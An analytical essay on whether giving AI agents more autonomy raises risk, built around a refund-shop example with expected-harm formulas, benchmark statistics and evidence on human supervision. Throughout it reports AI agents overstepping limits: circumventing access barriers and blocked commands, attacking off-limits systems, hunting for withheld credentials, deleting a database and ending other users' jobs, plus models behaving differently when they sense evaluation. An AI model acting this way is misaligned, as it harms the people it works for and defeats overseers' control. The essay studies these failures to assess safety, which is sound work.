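which gives p ≈ 0.6%, compared with about 2% for Sol. The real average for a single attempt is probably somewhat higher, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others and extra attempts add little where the first would have worked anyway.

These are large improvements, but 8.5% is still high if an attacker can send fifteen emails for free. The attacks also came from competitions held before Astra's release, so new attacks designed against it may succeed more often. But the benchmark consists of selected attacks, and most messages a refund agent reads would contain none. The rate measures how an agent responds to an attack, so a shop would also have to estimate how often someone attacks its agent.

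### Whether newer models are more restrained

An advocate of expansion could accept that skill with tools and restraint are different things, and still argue that they improve together. If so, a developer who waits for a more reliable model will get a more restrained one as well. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol mostly supports this:

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
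| Misaligned outcomes in workplace applications, without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive actions, without the policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Looked for a way around a barrier, such as an access-denied error | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or bypassed a command that a reviewing model had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
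| Serious misbehaviour flagged in simulated internal coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra was also more honest about an unavailable tool. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to disclose the problem in its final answer ten times as often as Astra did. So for these two models, one aspect of reliability and several aspects of restraint improved together.

The row about barriers most closely matches what happened at the Medicare portal. Astra looked for a way around a barrier in almost one in five runs, though OpenAI notes that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that other safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts. Unlike in the other results, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials in the simulated coding tasks. The PocketOS deletion began with such a search.

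OpenAI designed most of these tests and has an interest in the results. But it built the barrier and blocked-command tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to pass them.

In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra completed attacks on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to Help Net Security. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

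AISI ran this test without the classifiers that normally block such activity. The wording of the task also seems to have mattered a lot. In earlier AISI results that OpenAI published, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but then sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. The difference between the models may come partly from ability, since a less skilled model with the same inclination would complete fewer attacks. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often.

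Both sets of results are also hard to interpret because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could make them behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing is real. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, such remarks appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. In tasks where neither model made such a remark, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness doesn't seem to explain that improvement. Misbehaviour also occurs outside simulations. AISI has disclosed that, during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

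Even if newer models overstep less often, each lapse may do more harm because the models can do more. AISI built a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts. Serious flags in the coding tasks fell by about half from Sol to Astra. In the risk formula, that improvement disappears if the average lapse becomes a little more than twice as severe.

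## Whether risk stays level when an agent gets more tools and less supervision

More severe errors can cancel out an improvement in an agent's error rate, and so can other effects of added autonomy. An agent with more autonomy usually takes more actions, and people check fewer of them. So premise 5, that nothing else about the added autonomy raises risk, depends on how large these changes are compared with the improvement.

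### The break-even condition

Splitting the probability in the risk formula into the agent's errors and people's checks gives

expected harm = n × e × (1 − c) × s

Here n is the number of actions, e is the share of them that are harmful errors, c is the share of those errors that people catch before they take effect, and s is the average severity.

Suppose the refund agent takes 100 actions a day, 1% of them are harmful errors, and a clerk catches 90% of those errors. Then 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 harmful errors get through each day, or one every ten days. A new version makes harmful errors in only 0.2% of its actions, so the shop lets it take 1,000 actions a day with no review. Now 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 harmful errors get through each day, twenty times as many as before, even though the agent is five times as reliable.

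For expected harm to stay level or fall, the error rate has to fall by at least as much as everything else rises. With 1 for the old arrangement and 2 for the new one, the condition is

e₁ / e₂ ≥ (n₂ / n₁) × ((1 − c₂) / (1 − c₁)) × (s₂ / s₁)

In the example this is 10 × 10 × 1 = 100, so the error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.01%, which would also be hard to verify. Removing the clerk raises the requirement tenfold, as much as the increase in volume does.

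New tools can make the requirement stricter. If they double the average severity of errors, the error rate has to fall 200-fold. Adding tools can also raise the error rate, and even a tool that never fails can create a dangerous combination with the tools the agent already has.

### Errors over a long run

Expected harm is an average, so the shop can't tell from it how likely an agent is to finish a whole task without a mistake. If the agent gets each step right with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets n steps right is pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of 100 correct steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at this rate, the chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

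*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same assumptions. Solving pᴴ = s for H, where s is now the success rate that a developer wants, gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.8% accuracy, it has the same chance on a 346-step task, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets it handle tasks five times as long. But the shop's new agent takes 1,000 steps, ten times as many as before, and the chance that all of them are correct falls to 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14.

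In practice, an agent is more likely to make an error right after another error. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs, most of which had every step labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

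This clustering makes flawless runs more common than the simple formula predicts. At the software rates, the long-run share w of wrong steps satisfies w = 0.03 × (1 − w) + 0.404 × w, which gives about 4.8%. The software runs average 28 steps. If errors were independent at that rate, only about 25% of runs that long would have no mistakes. With clustering, a run that starts well has a 0.97²⁸ ≈ 43% chance of having none.

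Some of the clustering may occur because hard tasks produce more errors throughout. But one error also seems to make the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history lowered its later accuracy.

At a refund desk, errors can also cluster because they share a cause. An agent that misreads the refund policy may misread it for every customer. An average of two harms a day could mean two wrong refunds every day, or 1,000 wrong refunds on one day in 500. A clerk checking each refund might well stop the repeated error after the first few, but without review it could continue all day. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a similar split between runs that go fine and runs that derail catastrophically. It treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful baseline,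 not a confirmed law, and says that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what makes a run derail.

The formula also leaves out recovery from mistakes. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents failed the task 69.5% of the time after a first mistake. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they had less feedback to confirm a fix.

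Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show why recovery matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If agents never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. These numbers are made up, but they suggest that a supervisor can help both by catching errors in advance and by helping a run recover from those that get through. An unsupervised agent has to recover alone.

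Agents may be poor at acting on evidence of their errors. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures show that many of the failures were avoidable with information the agents already had, but not how often agents recover, because the study looked only at failed runs.

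Long runs may also make unsafe actions more severe. Rahman and colleagues' safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary for the task and 75% irreversible. Many happened late in a long run, when an agent deleted files or freed resources to keep going. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute.

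### A better-aligned model that poses more risk

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected customers. Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, meaning that it came closest to behaving as the company intends. But Anthropic also said that the model likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

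Anthropic compares this to mountain guides. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because they hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more remote places. The extra danger of those climbs can outweigh her extra caution.

The reasons Anthropic gives correspond closely to factors in the expected-harm formula:

| Anthropic's reason | What rises |
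|---|---|
| A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention or misunderstands a request | Severity |
| It often completes tasks in ways that users find less intuitive, so casual oversight is harder | The share of errors that nobody catches |
| It is useful with more autonomy and more powerful tools, so users have an incentive to watch it less | The number of actions, their severity and the share that nobody catches |

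Anthropic's experience fits this explanation. Because Mythos Preview was unusually reliable, staff used it widely, often with more access and less human interaction than they had given earlier models. They observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked it to end a single evaluation job, and it ended every other user's similar jobs too, despite being specifically warned to be careful. In several others, it searched the computer's memory for credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it.

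Anthropic says it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally. In tests that isolated the model's decisions, every version scored as less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The incidents arose in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard for the company to reproduce in automated tests. A developer who relied on the tests alone would have concluded that the new model was safe to use more freely, and Anthropic made roughly this mistake.

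Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". This is the judgment of a company with a stake in the answer, and it does not estimate the factors separately. It also leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, so it is little help in judging the risk of wrong refunds. But it explains how reliability can add risk. Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything the models did. A reliable model is better able to carry out a harmful action, and people are more willing to let it work alone.

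Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that the comparison with a mountain guide makes the risk look voluntary, since a climber can stay at home. They think people are more like passengers on a plane whose engine is AI. This is a fair point about consent, since the shop's customers did not choose its agent either. But it doesn't weaken Anthropic's reasoning, because greater skill and wider use can outweigh greater caution whether or not people agreed to the risk.

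Later models are not always more cautious. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rates the model slightly behind Mythos Preview on behavioural tests and says it still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

### How supervision changes with trust

People do supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and of the tool calls its customers' agents make. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

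Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company also thinks current models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The length of the longest turns nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and it rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

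The interruptions are weaker evidence of active monitoring than they seem. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of these may have prevented harm, but many were ordinary steering, and the study doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed. The users with 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start. And since Claude Code asks for approval by default, some of the change may just be people adjusting a setting to suit them.

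The evidence for unused capacity mostly concerns whether the agent can finish the work. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The tests had no real-world consequences, and Anthropic warns against comparing the estimate directly with the length of a turn. An agent that finishes half of its tasks could be very useful to a programmer who checks the results, but it would be a poor choice for paying refunds unsupervised.

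People also seem to supervise harder work less. They had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, the formula's factors aren't independent, because c tends to fall as n rises.

The study's most reassuring finding is that only 0.8% of almost a million sampled actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones, and a clerk could check eight far more carefully than 1,000. But somebody has to identify those eight first, and in Rahman and colleagues' audit, a simple text search missed 77% of the unsafe actions. The 0.8% is also an average from a sample in which nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo a lot. The share would probably be much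 higher for a refund agent, since a shop can't easily take back money it has paid to a customer. The share of actions that are irreversible is also a poor guide to how much harm they do. At PocketOS, a single call deleted the database.

### How many errors people catch

According to human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, people who watch a system that is nearly always right tend to become less vigilant. A more reliable system also gives them less practice at finding errors. Supervision could therefore get worse as an agent improves, and even experienced users who expect to notice a serious mistake may miss it.

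Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured a decline in how well people supervise an agent. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers caught only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

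Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a program called a classifier judges each action before it runs, replacing manual approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. Adding the testers' approval would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%, because they blocked just six commands that the classifier allowed.

The testers may have cared less than people working on their own code would. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, just before making it the default. Still, the result fits the behavior of ordinary users, who approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. People do push back when a decision seems worth their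 attention, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

The assumption that the shop's clerk catches 90% of errors now looks generous. Applying the measured rates to the example changes the comparison a lot:

| Arrangement | Actions a day | Harmful errors | Share caught | Harms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, careful clerk | 100 | 1% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Old agent, clerk who catches as little as the testers | 100 | 1% | 13.6% | 0.86 |
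| New agent, no review | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0% | 2.00 |
| New agent, classifier | 1,000 | 0.2% | 89% | 0.22 |

An inattentive clerk provides less protection, so the error rate has to fall only about 12-fold before the shop can remove review without raising risk. The new agent's fivefold improvement is still not enough. If a classifier replaced that clerk, the error rate would have to fall by only about a fifth, and the fivefold improvement would cut expected harm to a quarter of what it was. The agent could then have more autonomy at lower risk, but mostly because the check improved, not because the agent got better at using tools.

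The 89% figure is probably too high for most of a refund agent's errors. The experiment used obviously dangerous commands, while a refund for the wrong amount looks much like any other refund. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but points out that it would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

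### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and co-authors argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk rises with the amount of control that people give up. In the expected-harm formula, risk does rise this way if nothing else changes, because giving up control lowers the share of errors that people catch and usually raises the number of actions. The argument is strongest for full autonomy, because one error makes the next more likely and nobody is there to interrupt the run.

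But giving an agent more work often means people do less of it, and people make mistakes too. A shop that stops its agent at 100 refunds a day still has to handle the other 900 claims. Suppose clerks process those 900, and a share h of their refunds are harmful errors that nobody catches. The shop then expects 0.1 + 900 × h harmful errors a day, compared with 2 if the unreviewed agent handles everything. The two are equal when h is about 0.21%, or one refund in about 470. If h is higher, giving all the work to the agent reduces the expected harm, even without a classifier.

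This assumes that the agent's errors are no more severe than the clerks' and that the agent replaces human work. If the 900 actions are new, such as offers of compensation that the shop never used to make, there are no human errors to subtract. An average also hides the difference between 20 clerks who each misread a few claims and one agent that misreads them all in the same way. So an advocate of expansion has to show that people doing the same work would cause more harm, not just that people make mistakes.

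Some evidence suggests that closer supervision doesn't always mean less harm. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the data covered only flagged sessions. The two groups may have been doing different work, or the safety systems may have flagged their sessions for different reasons.

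Requiring approval too often can also lead people to turn approvals off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits if its agents can work with fewer interruptions, but the testers' results support its argument on this point.

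A developer can accept that people are bad at approving hundreds of routine commands without supporting full autonomy, and still want someone to be able to stop the agent. Auto mode lets the user interrupt, and it goes back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

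## What reliability measurements would have to show

The calculations of expected harm assumed a known error rate, such as 1% or 0.2%. In practice, the shop has to estimate that rate from tests. The usual test result is the average share of tasks an agent completes, which is a poor basis for the estimate.

### Succeeding every time

Suppose two refund agents each handle 90% of claims correctly. The first fails on every claim paid with a gift card and on no others. The second fails at random. The shop can send gift-card claims to a clerk and leave the rest to the first agent, but it doesn't know which of the second agent's claims to check.

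Repeated attempts at the same task separate the two. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench*, the 2024 predecessor of τ²-Bench, introduced this measure for work such as customer service. Tests of programming ability more often use pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, then

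pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the two refund agents, with k = 8, this gives:

| | Average success | Pass^8 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on gift cards | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails at random | 90% | 43% | Nearly 100% |

Pass@8 measures whether an agent succeeds at least once in eight attempts. This suits a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works. A shop needs each refund to be right the first time, so choosing its agent by pass@8 can favor the less reliable one.

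Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. For 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 8, that is 35%, while 0.9⁸ is 43%. Testing many tasks this way takes a lot of runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks that change a database, uses 20 runs per task, or more than 10,000 runs for each agent.

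The gap between the two measures persists in recent models. On 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one of three attempts for 54% of tasks, but in all three attempts (pass^3) for only 31%. In one of the benchmark's three task categories, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

### Twelve measures of reliability

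Rabanser and colleagues go well beyond repeated success. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them:

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request |
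| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

Their formula for outcome consistency is

C_out = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. With five runs, a task contributes 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. A task also contributes 1 if the agent fails every time, because the formula separates consistency from accuracy. GLM-5.3-Flash would have had perfect outcome consistency on 18 DMAIC-Bench tasks that it never got right in three attempts. The score therefore means little without the success rate beside it.

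To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort tasks into groups by the agent's stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here n_b of the N tasks fall in group b, ȳ_b is their success rate and c̄_b is their average stated confidence. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every refund and gets 90% of them right has a perfect score of 1, but the shop still can't tell which refunds to check. A separate measure, discrimination, addresses this problem. It is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score about 50%.

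For safety, they subtract the risk per task from 1:

R_saf = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity, given a violation]

A language model judges the severity of each violation, and the formula then gives it a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They deliberately leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a high average. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. This is sensible, but it solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is also an average. The same agent would get a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. The weights also make the worst violation count only four times as much as a minor one, whereas a deleted database can cost a shop thousands of times as much as a wrong refund. A developer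 who wants to use this score to decide how much autonomy to give an agent would have to replace the weights with estimates of real costs.

### What 24 months of new models changed

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

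Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made some tool calls fail, changed the format of data and tools, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models often equalled or beat larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but to take them in a different order, which makes it harder to audit what they did.

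Calibration improved more, especially in Claude models. But on the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This is a problem for the common compromise of letting an agent act alone when it is confident and having it ask a person when it isn't. Most of these agents would have chosen which airline cases to send to a person about as well as random selection.

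The newest models broke rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, so the improvement doesn't remove the kind of error that matters most to the shop.

Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ as much as the two at the refund desk, which is a reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

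They acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, that they tested only one surrounding program for each benchmark, and that a language model judged safety. The sample was also too small to reveal much about rare harm. They ran 26 tasks five times each, and an agent that did severe harm once in 1,000 runs would have an 88% chance of completing all 130 runs without doing any. They argue that their measures could have exposed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release. That may be true if the agent often ignored instructions, but a test of this size would probably have missed a rare lapse.

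### Why tool faults barely lowered the scores

Most of the 15 models in the Princeton test had near-perfect scores for robustness to tool faults, though none of the faults was a plausible but wrong value. Explicit errors (timeouts, server errors, rate limits and failed connections) made up 90% of the faults, incomplete responses 5%, malformed responses 3% and empty responses 2%. The fault-injection test used different faults, which may explain why agents in that test noticed only 58.8% of corrupted values.

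Few of the faults reached the agent, either. The software selected 20% of calls for a fault. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each of those calls up to three times itself, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls in which the agent saw a fault was therefore about

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

Incomplete responses reached the agent in only about one call in 950. On a task with ten calls, the agent would see at least one fault of any kind about 19% of the time. The robustness score divides accuracy with faults by accuracy without them, so even an agent that failed every task with a visible fault would score about 0.81. The agents scored higher than that, which suggests that they cope well with an occasional error message but is hardly evidence about how they handle quiet failures.

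A test of quiet failures also has to record when the agent could first have detected the failure. In one of *SSCBench*'s faults, a tool reports that it has changed a flight, but the reservation has not changed. An agent could discover this by rereading the reservation, but might do so only after telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 44 runs across the study, an agent relied on false information and evidence against that information appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and only afterwards in the other 27.

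All 44 count towards the harm a shop should expect, but they call for different remedies. In 17, the agent had the evidence and failed to act on it. In the other 27, the agent needed to check earlier, or the tool needed to return proof that the change had gone through.

### How many clean runs are enough

Serious errors are the ones a shop most needs to know about, and a good agent may make none during a test. A clean record still leaves room for a substantial error rate. If the true rate is ε and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

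(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. The bound shrinks slowly:

| Clean runs | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Taneja and Weber (2026) use this calculation in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* to criticise a common rule that lets an agent take a type of action alone after ten clean approvals, because an agent that would get a quarter of those actions wrong could pass. Both work for Pheo, a company that makes software for controlling agents' actions, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on who employs them.

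The bound applies to each action, so a shop also has to multiply it by the number of actions. After 3,000 clean refunds, the rate of harmful errors could still be as high as 0.1%, which at 1,000 refunds a day means one harmful error a day on average. The new refund agent needed an error rate of 0.01% to replace a careful clerk without added risk, and showing that rate would take about 30,000 clean refunds.

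The shop needs more runs if errors occur during the test. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. By the same method, showing a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000, 4,700 and 6,300 runs respectively.

The developer also has to choose the pass mark and the rule for ending the tests before seeing any results. A developer who keeps testing until the results look good, or picks the pass mark afterwards, will approve bad agents more often than the stated confidence implies. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests agents on clinical cases, avoids this by using one set of cases to choose the threshold for acting without review, then measuring success on 375 others with that threshold fixed. It calculates a 95% bound only for the cases the agent handled alone. For the rest, it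 assumes a success rate for human review, and that assumption could matter a lot if reviewers are as inattentive as the testers who missed most of the dangerous commands.

Comparing ways of responding to a failure can take even more runs. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a test with 128 runs per response identified the best response in 97.9% of cases when it was 40 percentage points better than the alternatives. When the margin was 6 points, a test with 512 runs per response reached a conclusion less than 0.1% of the time. A gain of a few points in 50 runs is therefore very weak evidence that a change to an agent's error handling has helped.

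Testing where errors are most likely reduces the number of runs needed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend this approach, known as accelerated testing, in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, and suggest conditions such as corrupted memory, tool faults and misleading content. Suppose that one refund in 100 involves a gift card and that the agent makes serious errors only on those. Then 300 gift-card refunds without a serious error would put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate for gift-card refunds and 0.01% for all refunds, which would otherwise take 30,000 ordinary refunds to establish. But this works only if the shop is right about where the errors are, and agents often fail where nobody thought to look.

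### The limits of testing

Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in the 1990s that testing alone cannot support such claims, and that confidence in them must rest at least partly on other evidence, such as how engineers designed the system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) examines the same difficulty for self-driving cars.

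Another classic result describes what a clean record predicts. Suppose that before the test, the shop considers every error rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. So after 3,000 clean refunds, the odds that the next 3,000 would also be clean are about even, and the new agent would process that many in three days.

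That starting assumption is too pessimistic for most agents, because the shop usually knows something already. If a thousand similar shops have used the same agent without trouble, the shop may need only a much shorter test of its own. The 3/n rule ignores this evidence, and an advocate of expansion could fairly object to that. But the evidence counts only as far as the other shops resemble this one in their tools, policies and customers. The title of *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) suggests that differences in customers can matter too.

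### When a clean record misleads

The statistics also rest on assumptions that a test can't check by itself, and several ordinary features of agents violate those assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical bounds on what agents can do, warns that the main danger is that people will treat these bounds as unconditional claims of safety.

Runs are rarely independent. Suppose the shop tests 60 scenarios 50 times each, for 3,000 clean runs. If the agent does much the same thing every time it meets the same scenario, the later runs add little. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is

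n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ = 0.3, the 3,000 runs are worth about 190 independent ones, and the upper bound is 1.6% instead of 0.1%. If the outcome never varies within a scenario, they are worth only 60, and the bound is almost 5%. Kraishan dealt with this by basing the main statistical tests on the 24 tasks, without treating the 1,694 trials as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors don't have to assume independence at all.

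Measuring pass^k requires many runs of the same task, but establishing a low upper bound on the rate of rare errors requires many different tasks. Evaluators with a limited testing budget therefore have to trade one off against the other.

Errors can be dependent because they share a cause. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in a trial alongside the normal process. The agent processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The same rule could have affected many other customers, so it would have been a mistake to treat the two misses as independent. They were also far more serious than most errors, since the bank is legally liable for a missed match.

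Clustering can also make improvement look more certain than it is. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during road tests. Waymo's rate of these events per mile seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points under the usual assumption that events are independent. But the events varied about twice as much as that assumption allows. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero. If a shop sees its agent's error rate fall for a few months, the apparent improvement could easily be just as uncertain.

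Supervision can also make the record misleading. If a clerk corrects the agent's refunds before they go out, customers may receive almost perfect refunds even though the agent makes many mistakes. The shop therefore has to record what the agent proposed before anyone changed it, and measure how often a check catches this agent's own errors. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliability of separate components unless their failures are independent, and they cite evidence that agents running on the same model often fail together. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time and a checking agent misses 10% of errors on a standard test, the combined error rate is 0.1% only if the checker also misses just 10% of this agent's errors.

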